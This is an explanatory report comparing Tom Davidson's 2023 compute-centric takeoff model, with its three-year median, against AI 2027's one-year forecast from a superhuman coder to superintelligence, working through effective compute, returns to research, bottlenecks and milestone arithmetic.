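# Why AI 2027 predicts a faster takeoff than the 2023 compute-centric model

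## What takeoff means and how it is measured

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a substantial part of valuable cognitive work to far exceeding humans at it. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a median of about three years, measured from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median of about one year, but measures from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, much faster and in many copies. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

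Davidson set out to build a general framework for studying takeoff. He started from Bio Anchors, an earlier model that forecasts human-level AI from the computation needed to train it, and added the effects of AI helping with AI research. To model these effects, he adapted equations that economists use for automation and growth. The report comes with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, and an online version where readers can enter their own figures.

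*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of the coming years that draws on more than a dozen tabletop exercises. *Takeoff Forecast*, one of its five research supplements, explains why a takeoff of about a year is plausible. According to AI 2027's *Research* page, the supplements exist because the main text could not fully justify several key forecasts. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that specific hypotheses are worth working through even if a particular one is unlikely. The one-year median is itself a forecast, but it takes as given the scenario's date for the superhuman coder, March 2027.

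Neither work claims much precision. Davidson wrote that his probabilities were "still massively in flux", and in December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Davidson says he knows of no very principled way to choose when takeoff starts and ends. One option was to use economic growth, for example by counting the years between GDP growing at 5% a year and at 30% a year. Growth is easy to measure, but AI could become far more capable while bottlenecks elsewhere held back its effect on output. He settled on the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" means that AI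 can perform the task and that there is enough computing power for it to replace every human who does it.

World GDP is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to human labour, so AI that took over 20% of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could carry AI past 5%, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. The measure concerns what AI could do if organisations adopted it, so actual economic impact could lag, and he generally expects it to.

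Kokotajlo and Lifland leave the economy out of their milestones and measure AI mostly by its skill at AI research. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson starts earlier because he thinks the larger disagreement about takeoff speed is about the period before human-level AI, when AI is already hugely consequential.

Stating a takeoff's length in years avoids the confusion caused by the older labels "slow" and "fast". A slow takeoff meant a gradual one, in which weak AI speeds up research a little and stronger AI speeds it up a lot. A fast takeoff meant a sudden jump from far below human ability to human level or beyond. Scott Alexander, who explained Davidson's report on his blog Astral Codex Ten and later helped rewrite the text of *AI 2027*, had used these terms himself but came to think them misleading. A gradual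 takeoff can still be over in a few years, and AI on the gradual path is more capable than AI on the sudden path until the jump comes.

### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

AI systems improve because developers use more computation, usually called compute, and find better ways of using it. The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. More compute comes from hardware, either better chips or more of them. Software covers the rest: the algorithms, the training data, and the techniques that developers apply after the main training run.

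Hardware and software multiply, and their product is effective compute:

effective compute = software × physical compute

In Davidson's example, one FLOP spent on training with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. A developer who repeated a 2020 training run with 2025 algorithms, on the same chips for the same time, would then have ten times the effective compute. On this measure, software doubles when algorithms use each physical FLOP twice as efficiently, which has the same effect as doubling the number of FLOP.

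Physical compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. In a made-up example, suppose that over some years software improves fourfold, chips deliver 2.5 times as many FLOP per dollar, and spending on the largest training run grows tenfold. The effective compute used in the largest run then grows by a factor of 4 × 2.5 × 10 = 100.

Factors of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a 10,000-fold increase is four. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so the three improvements in the example, at about 0.6, 0.4 and 1 OOMs, total two. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train its language model GPT-3 as it used for the previous model, GPT-2, an increase of about 2.5 OOMs.

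Effective compute rests on the assumption that better algorithms only reduce the compute a given result requires. If so, some enormous amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) distinguish efficiency improvements, which let a new system do roughly what an old one did with less compute, from capability improvements, which let it do something the old one could not do or did badly. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since a developer can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable system. They also think capability improvements, which are much harder to measure, may have mattered more in recent years.

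### Software improving software

AI that does AI research produces better AI, which can do the next round of research better or in greater numbers. This feedback loop can run through chips as well as software, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think the software loop is stronger, because a better algorithm can go into the next AI almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. In a software-only intelligence explosion, better algorithms make AI progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Davidson's 2023 report calls this a "software-only singularity".

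The feedback loop is strong because many copies of an AI system can run at once. Training a system takes far more compute than running it, and Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading system could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of copies those chips can run. Diminishing returns weaken the loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

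They use a toy model to show how progress depends on both the difficulty of research and the size of the workforce. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers required grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

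### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, written r, put this contest into one number: how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort means all the research anyone has done on the problem so far, so that 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do. In symbols:

software ∝ (cumulative research)^r

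To double software, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. When AI supplies the labour, the workforce has doubled in the meantime, which halves the time:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, so software grows at a steady exponential rate. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice as large needs 1.35 times as long. At r = 3, each doubling takes only 1.26 times as much research, so the time falls to 0.63 times that of the previous doubling. In every row of the table, the first doubling takes about a month. Eth and Davidson give the series for r = 0.7 and r = 3; the last row is this report's own calculation.

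| Days for each successive doubling of software | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7, AI does the research | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| r = 1, AI does the research | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| r = 3, AI does the research | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| r = 3, a fixed human team does the research | 30 | 38 | 48 | 60 | 76 |

Five doublings make software 32 times better. That takes about 300 days at r = 0.7 and about 73 days at r = 3 (own calculation). Even the slower case is fast. Eth and Davidson compare it, very roughly, with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time they wrote, including gains from more and better chips. The pace also depends on who does the research. In the last row, progress by a human team of constant size slows down even at r = 3, because better software doesn't enlarge the team.

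Taken literally, the formula for r = 3 fits infinitely many doublings into less than three months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) avoids this impossible result by letting r fall as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of compute can do. Progress begins to slow once r drops below 1. The paper also accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, since a hundred people rarely achieve in one month what one person achieves in a hundred months. This changes the factor from 2^(1/r − 1) to 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where a smaller p means that extra parallel workers add less. With p at one half, the series for r = 3 would begin 30, 24, 19 (own calculation). Doublings still get shorter only when r is above 1.

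An estimate of r also depends on what counts as a doubling of software. In Davidson's 2023 report, a doubling means twice the efficiency per FLOP. In his later papers with Eth and with Houlden, it means any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland count doublings in the value of the AI's research labour. The same history of progress can therefore yield different values of r, which partly explains why the forecasters disagree about it.

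### The AI research progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the AI research progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. It is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than they would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it. The comparison assumes that neither side adds much compute. Researchers on the side without AI may still experiment on AI systems or use them in fixed roles such as producing training data, but AI may not choose, design or carry out their research.

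The multiplier applies only to software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute. If compute kept growing at its current pace while software improved five times as fast, AI overall would improve about three times as fast (own calculation: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3).

Progress can slow down while the multiplier rises, because the human pace it is measured against can fall faster. Suppose a fixed human team would need 150 days for a doubling of software, and AI, at a multiplier of 5, needs 30. Suppose also that labour is the only input to research, so that the multiplier doubles along with software. If r is 0.7, the next doubling would take the humans about 400 days and AI, now at a multiplier of 10, about 40, so progress has slowed. If r is 3, it would take the humans about 190 days and AI about 19, so progress has sped up (own calculations).

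## The 2023 compute-centric model and its three-year passage to full automation

To estimate how long takeoff will last, Davidson starts with the gap in effective compute between training AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do all of them. He divides that gap by how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff would last eight to twelve years if human investment alone drove that growth, and about five if AI also contributed to the research. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs shortens the estimate to about three years.

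### Performing tasks and automating them

In *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of the 2023 study, Davidson weights each task by its share of all the money people earned in 2020. He calculates earnings from a task by multiplying the hours each worker spent on it by that worker's hourly pay. If 1% of all pay went to time spent writing emails, that task would count for 1%. The tasks are small, because a job such as giving a presentation involves many steps and AI may manage some of them and not others. Manual jobs count in part because they include cognitive tasks, such as a plumber working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next.

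Performing a task takes only one copy of an AI, while automating it takes enough copies to replace everyone who does it. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks. Takeoff ends when AI could automate them all. In his results, the two dates are usually less than a year apart, because running AI takes so much less compute than training it. On his best guesses, developers could run about ten trillion copies of AGI by the time they had trained it.

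In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson concluded that the AI of early 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, far below the 20% at which takeoff starts. He noted that automating 1% would add about $500 billion a year to world GDP, while valuations of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

### Distance and speed

The calculation rests on two equations:

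effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

takeoff time = effective FLOP gap ÷ average speed

The effective FLOP gap is the difference in effective training compute between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform 100%. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, the first would take 10^32 FLOP to train and the second, AGI, would take 10^36, a gap of 4 OOMs. The evidence, from machine learning and biology, is weak enough that he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. When he wrote the report, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

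Software, FLOP per dollar and spending multiply together, so their growth rates add. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, so one OOM a year is about 230%. The table gives the rates he expects from human investment once investors grasp what AI is worth. It splits spending into the world's total spending on compute and the share of that compute used in the largest training run.

| Factor | Growth per year | Davidson's reasoning |
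|---|---|---|
| Software | 31% | Cumulative research spending grows 25% a year, and each doubling of it has brought about 1.25 doublings of software |
| FLOP per dollar | About 23% at first, then faster | Spending on chip research rises |
| World spending on compute | 22% | Past growth of chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the expansion of munitions production in wartime |
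| Share of compute in the largest run | 72%, until it reaches a cap | Developers still have room to concentrate chips on one run |

Together these come to roughly 0.7 OOMs a year, falling to about 0.4 once the share of compute in the largest run stops rising. If the rising share covers one of the four OOMs, the other factors have to cover the remaining three at about 0.4 a year. That takes about eight years, for an average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year. If the gap were only two OOMs, the rising share would cover half of it and crossing it would take two to three years.

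Even this version is faster than Bio Anchors, whose growth rates would cross the same four orders of magnitude in 11 to 15 years. Davidson expects spending to grow for longer and to respond as AGI approaches. He is cautious about software, following Bio Anchors in assuming that the algorithms that matter for AGI have doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. A faster rate would shorten takeoff.

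Four further changes take the estimate from eight years to three:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 8 years | 4 OOMs at 0.5 a year |
| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | About 12 years | The simulation includes delays and bottlenecks that the toy model leaves out |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | About 5 years | AI speeds up research and economic growth |
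| Median of many runs with varied inputs | About 4 years | Ruling out impossible combinations lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs |
| The same, with AI research easier to automate than other work | About 3 years | AI is already speeding up research when takeoff starts |

### How the simulation runs

The research organisation Epoch AI coded and ran the simulation for Davidson, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the online version. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation is built around three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, AI labour, and capital such as machines and equipment, except that software research uses compute for experiments in place of capital.

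In each time step, the simulation multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the size of the largest training run. That size determines which tasks AI can perform. AI takes over those tasks if there is enough compute to run it, and people move to the tasks that remain. The simulation then uses production functions to calculate economic output and the amount of research done. Research improves algorithms and chips, and higher output leaves more money for training, so the largest training run grows in the next time step.

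The model ties the share of tasks that AI automates to the compute used to train it. In the best-guess scenario, AI automates 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36. The code sets the other points at fixed proportions of the gap between these two, so automation begins at 10^30 FLOP and reaches 5% at about 10^30.6, 10% at 10^31.1 and 50% at 10^33.7 (own calculation). AI therefore automates half of all tasks before it is halfway across the gap, which gives automation plenty of time to speed up the remaining progress.

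Davidson uses semi-endogenous growth models, in which progress depends on research effort and gets harder as it accumulates. Their forecasts differ from an extrapolation of past progress only if research effort stops growing at its past rate. If research spending is about to grow faster and AI is about to do some of the work, extrapolation would be too pessimistic. The models still assume that the past relationship between effort and progress will hold, so Davidson simulates a wide range of returns to research.

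With automation switched off, the best-guess simulation takes about 12 years to cross the gap, 50% longer than the toy model. The simulation includes frictions that the toy model ignores. Better chip designs take time to reach production, sometimes because manufacturers must upgrade or build a factory. New chips add to an existing stock, so the stock grows more gradually than production. Researchers also get in each other's way as their numbers grow.

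### What automation adds

Davidson explains the effect of automation with a simplified economy without capital. At first people do every task, and output is proportional to their number. Then AI automates half the tasks, and people move to the other half, where twice as many work on each task. AI at least matches them on the tasks it has taken over, or it would not have replaced them, so output doubles.

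AI can soon do far more than match them, because developers can run many more AI systems than there are people. How much the extra AI labour helps depends on how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. A thousand times as much of one kind of work may be worth little if the project is waiting for something only people can do. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

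output = [average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck. When ρ is negative, the tasks that get the least work hold output down, and the more negative it is, the tighter they hold it. Let x be the share of tasks that AI has automated. With unlimited AI labour, the automated tasks drop out of the average. On each of the others, people do 1/(1 − x) times as much work as before, so output is (own derivation):

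[(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating a share x of tasks then multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the remaining tasks, and by at most 1/(1 − x)^3, no matter how many AI systems run.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
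| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The ceiling is sensitive to ρ. At ρ = −1 the exponent would be 2, and automating half the tasks could raise output fourfold at most (own calculation). As ρ approaches zero, the ceiling disappears. Davidson calls the evidence he used to choose −0.5 only weakly relevant. The economists Jones and Tonetti provide some support for taking bottlenecks seriously. They use a similar task-based model to account for American productivity growth, and calculate that 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. By this estimate, most of the growth depended on automating more tasks, and improving machines at already automated tasks would have added little on its own.

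The same formula applies to research, with research done per year in place of output. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post on his main conclusions, Davidson estimates how much automation will speed up AI research at the start of takeoff. His conservative guess is that AI will have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making progress about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive guess is that it will have automated 40%, making progress about 1.8 times as fast. Both speed-ups are near the bottom of the ranges the formula allows, which are 1.25 to 1.95 for 20% and 1.67 to 4.6 for 40% (own calculation). He thinks there is about a 15% chance that the effect will be smaller than the conservative guess and about a 30% chance that it will be larger than the aggressive one.

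In the full model, capital also performs a fixed fraction of the tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. This keeps output finite even after AI can do all the cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold. He expects capital to hold back research much less, since vast numbers of brilliant researchers could speed up science far more than they could increase the supply of houses.

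### Why takeoff becomes two and a half times shorter

In the simulations, automation shortens the full takeoff from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson found that a very simple model gives the same factor. In this model, the remaining distance to full automation falls from 1 to 0. Without the speedup from automation, progress has a constant speed of 1, so covering the last f of the distance takes f units of time.

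With automation, the speed is 1/x when a distance x remains. When half the distance is left, progress is twice as fast, and when a tenth is left it is ten times as fast. This is the smallest increase in the table above, if the share of tasks still to automate equals the remaining distance. The time to cover the last part is then the sum of many small steps, each taking x times as long as it would without automation:

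time with automation = ∫ x dx from 0 to f = f²/2

Takeoff starts with 20% of tasks automated, so f, the fraction left to automate, is 0.8. The crossing to full automation takes f²/2, or 0.32 units of time, instead of f, or 0.8, which makes it 2/f, or 2.5, times faster. With human investment the crossing would take 12 years, so this speedup shortens it to 4.8 years, close to the five years in the simulation.

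The toy model works because two simplifications roughly offset each other. It uses the smallest possible effect of automation, which makes takeoff too slow, and it ignores diminishing returns to research, which makes takeoff too fast. The simulation accounts for both. If the gap is wide, research has more time to become harder, so the toy model's short-run formula overstates progress.

### The investment wake-up

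Investment grows at different rates before and after what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments and companies recognise the economic and strategic potential of AI. He expected a wake-up because he believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world GDP, while investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions.

In the model, wake-up raises the annual growth of human labour in software research from about 20% to 25%, and that of labour and capital in hardware research from about 4% to 17%. Davidson based the hardware figure partly on how fast American defence and space research grew after the Second World War. The largest training run also starts to take a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. Developers devote more compute to running AI that does AI research, up to about a fifth of the world's compute for software research alone.

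In the main text of the summary, he puts wake-up at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks and calls that his current best guess, but a footnote gives 3%. The results probably use 6%, and the difference is small in any case. Automating 6% of tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year, and 3% about half that. In the best-guess scenario, the two points are a third of an OOM apart, or roughly a year of progress (own calculation). Both come before takeoff starts at 20%, so investment grows at the higher rates throughout takeoff.

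The model uses a single date for convenience. Davidson admits that he has no model of why companies invest and calls his assumptions about it "hacky". Investors in the model respond to one threshold, not to profits or to what competitors are doing.

### The range of outcomes

Because the model's inputs are uncertain, Davidson and Epoch AI ran it 10,000 times with randomly chosen values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Davidson had set a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value for each input. Each random value had an equal chance of falling between the conservative value and the best guess or between the best guess and the aggressive value. They drew the compute needed for AGI from an adjusted version of the probability distribution in Bio Anchors.

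The simulation strongly correlates growth in software research spending with growth in hardware research spending, because if one is fast, the other probably is too. It correlates the training requirement for AGI more weakly with the size of the gap and with the growth of investment. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes, but the simulation also keeps every input between its conservative and aggressive values, which has the opposite effect.

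The simulation also redrew any set of inputs that wrongly implied existing AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. For example, if AGI required 10^30 FLOP and the gap were six OOMs, AI trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform 20% of tasks, but the largest training run at the time had already used more than that. The rule excluded large gaps most often, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

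The table shows the results in years for runs that reach full automation by 2100, next to Davidson's final adjusted probabilities.

| Percentile | Simulation: whole economy | Simulation: software and hardware research | Davidson: whole economy | Davidson: software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
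| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

Takeoff in AI research takes longer than takeoff in the whole economy because it is measured from an earlier point. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work because AI companies know the work well, they face few obstacles to using AI in it, and there is plenty of code for AI to learn from. Economy-wide takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of the tasks in the economy. By then, AI may already be doing 40% or more of the tasks in AI research, and progress is already fast. Research takeoff starts when AI can do only 20% of research tasks and has sped up progress much less.

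Most of the acceleration comes late. In the median results, software doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years off and every 1.2 years when it is two years off. With one year to go, it doubles in about ten weeks.

In most simulations where takeoff lasts less than a year, the gap is small and there is ample room to concentrate chips on the largest training run. AI has often automated much of AI research before takeoff begins in these simulations. Both the gap and the room to concentrate chips depend on how much compute AGI needs, which affected takeoff speed more than any other input. A low requirement limits the gap, because the whole gap has to fit between existing AI and AGI. It also means that takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to 10^31, the median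 takeoff fell to 1.7 years for the economy and 3.7 years for research. After the training requirement and the gap, the most influential inputs were how much researchers get in each other's way and the returns to software research.

The headline median takeoff of 2.9 years is also less exact than it looks, since the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years. It also gives a median date for full automation of 2045, while Davidson's summary gives 2043.

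Davidson adjusted the results in two ways. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might jump across even a wide gap, which the model doesn't allow for. He thought there was about a 6% chance that a single advance near human level would be worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to account for delays in putting AI to use and for tedious work the model omits, such as gathering data. For the whole economy, the adjustments nearly cancel at the median but push the extremes further apart. For research, they raise the median from 4.3 years to 5.

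### Objections to the economics

When AI takes over a task in the simulation, the people who did it start on other tasks at once, so there is no unemployment until AI can do everything. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic and that delays in reassigning workers would slow takeoff, since fewer people would be improving AI. But he argues that these delays matter most when AI replaces whole occupations. AI might put truck drivers out of work altogether, but in AI research he expects it to take over parts of people's jobs while the same people carry on with the rest. Since most of the acceleration comes from AI research, he doubts that a better treatment of the labour market would change the length of takeoff much.

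The model also assumes that organisations use AI as soon as it is ready. This makes its economic forecasts hard to believe. In the median results, world output one year before full automation is doubling every 0.7 years, a rate Davidson himself considers too high. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, provided that it does what people intend. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers and companies will resist being replaced, and people will be wary of handing over decisions.

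His three-year estimate is about what AI could do, so slow adoption in most of the economy affects it only indirectly, through the money available for training. Slow adoption in AI research and chip production would matter more, but he expects adoption to be quicker there because regulators pay less attention to work that customers never see. His definition of "readily" also allows for some delay, since AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could adopt it within a year.

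The investment assumptions are harder to defend because, as Davidson concedes, AI companies might not capture enough of the value they create to pay for ever larger training runs, even after wake-up. Capability in the model also depends only on compute and algorithms, and Davidson considers the omission of training data and training environments a significant limitation. If good data for the harder tasks ran out, progress could slow and investors could pull back, even if AGI did not require an extraordinary amount of compute.

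That possibility weakens the model's result that takeoff lasts more than ten years only if AGI is very hard to develop. Davidson found it difficult to get such a long takeoff without a training requirement of at least 10^38 FLOP. He argues that AI worth trillions of dollars a year would attract huge investment and speed up research, so only a very distant goal could take another decade to reach. This argument is strong when more money and AI labour are enough to produce progress, but it applies much less to a takeoff that stalls because something else is missing.

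Another objection is that the model fixes its list of tasks at those of 2020, although automation has always created new kinds of work. Davidson estimates that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, by methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. He takes this as a reason to allow for a long takeoff, since AI might automate 20% of cognitive tasks in a similarly narrow way. He suggests accounting for tasks that do not exist yet by including them in the training requirement for AGI and making the bottleneck parameter ρ more negative. Both changes require a forecast of the new tasks, which the model can't provide.

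The scale that links training compute to tasks is also flawed, because raising the estimate for the hardest tasks can lower the estimate for the easiest ones. Suppose the hardest tasks turn out to need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, while the 20% mark stays at 10^32 FLOP. The training requirement rises to 10^39 FLOP and the gap widens to seven OOMs. Because the code spaces every point in proportion to the gap, the 5% mark drops from about 10^30.6 FLOP to 10^29.5 (own calculation), and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. Davidson sees some sense in the link, since tasks that are spread out above 20% may well be spread out below it too. But the spacing affects the length of takeoff, which in this example is 11 years instead of 8.6 if the marks below 20% stay where they were and the 50% mark moves closer to the end.

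## AI 2027's model and its one-year path from superhuman coder to superintelligence

Davidson infers what AI can do from its training compute, while Kokotajlo and Lifland start from four capability milestones. They estimate how long people without AI help would take to get from each milestone to the next, then adjust for how much AI would speed up the work. People alone would need more than a century to get from the first milestone to the last. With AI speeding up research progress by a factor that rises from 5 to 2,000, it would take about a year.

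Kokotajlo and Lifland base their argument for such a large speedup mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, so extra or faster researchers soon end up waiting for results. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think taste varies widely even among the staff of leading AI companies, and see no sign that the best people are close to a limit. They guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans.

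Sceptics reply that AI can only get more out of scarce compute once it is smarter than human researchers, so an intelligence explosion couldn't begin before then. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander agrees that compute holds research back, but argues that intelligence helps in many small ways much earlier, and that these gains compound. For example, he argues that making existing researchers think faster must help somewhat, even if adding more researchers doesn't.

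### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. A superhuman coder excels at carrying them out. To qualify, it must be efficient enough for a company to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers on 5% of its compute, roughly the share they expect companies to use for automated research by then. Each agent must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The coder's research taste probably matches that of a researcher at about the 25th percentile of the company's staff, so elite human scientists still set the direction and manage large teams of agents.

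A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for speed and number of copies, but does the whole job of the best human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the leading company to have the equivalent of ten million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in 2027. The company could run about 200,000 copies on 5% of those chips, which they equate to 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans.

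A superintelligent AI researcher is also just as fast and numerous, and its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. AI 2027 measures these gaps on a log scale, so doubling a gap means squaring a ratio. If the best researcher's work were worth three times the median researcher's, the superintelligent AI researcher's work would be worth nine times the best researcher's. Superintelligence has to meet a similar standard at every cognitive task, but the comparison is with the best and median professionals in the whole field instead of at one company.

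| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
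| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The scenario reaches superintelligence four months before the median because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the story's dates, which they consider nearly as plausible. The intervals are very wide. The forecast has a median of about a year but also gives at least a 10% chance that superintelligence won't arrive before 2100.

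### From human years to calendar years

The human-only times come from a thought experiment in which a company has just built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. The company's staff and stock of chips stay the same size, and no training run may use more compute than the one that produced the coder. The human-only time is how long the company's researchers would then take to build a superhuman AI researcher.

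AI 2027 estimates how long each step takes by dividing the time people would need without AI by how many times faster AI makes research. Lifland explained to AXRP that this makes sense because the human-only time already allows for diminishing returns, and the multiplier compares people and AI working on the same remaining problems. If people would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year.

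The simulation also lets the multiplier rise along the way. Let T be the human-only time, a the multiplier at the start of a step and b the multiplier at the end. If the multiplier rises exponentially, it is a × (b/a)^p once researchers have done a fraction p of the work. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives:

calendar time = T × (1 − a/b) ÷ (a × ln(b/a))

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, the formula gives 4 × (1 − 5/25) ÷ (5 × ln 5) = 3.2 ÷ 8.05, or about 0.40 years. The formula and its results are this report's own calculation, and the table compares them with the published results.

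| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Median in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the multiplier rises exponentially "over time", which could mean human-only time or calendar time. The formula assumes human-only time, as does the code for their companion forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives. The published results also fit human-only time. If the multiplier rose exponentially with calendar time, the last two steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, well short of the published medians (own calculation).

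The formula gives 0.40 years for the first step and the simulation gives 0.3, because the formula omits the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. When 15% of runs take no time, the overall median is the 41st percentile of the remaining runs, which is about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years. The same method gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years, compared with the published 0.95 (own calculations).

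The published 80% interval for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher runs from 0.04 to 56 years, but 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula converts 380 human-only years to about six calendar years, which also fits the upper date of 2034 in the milestone table.

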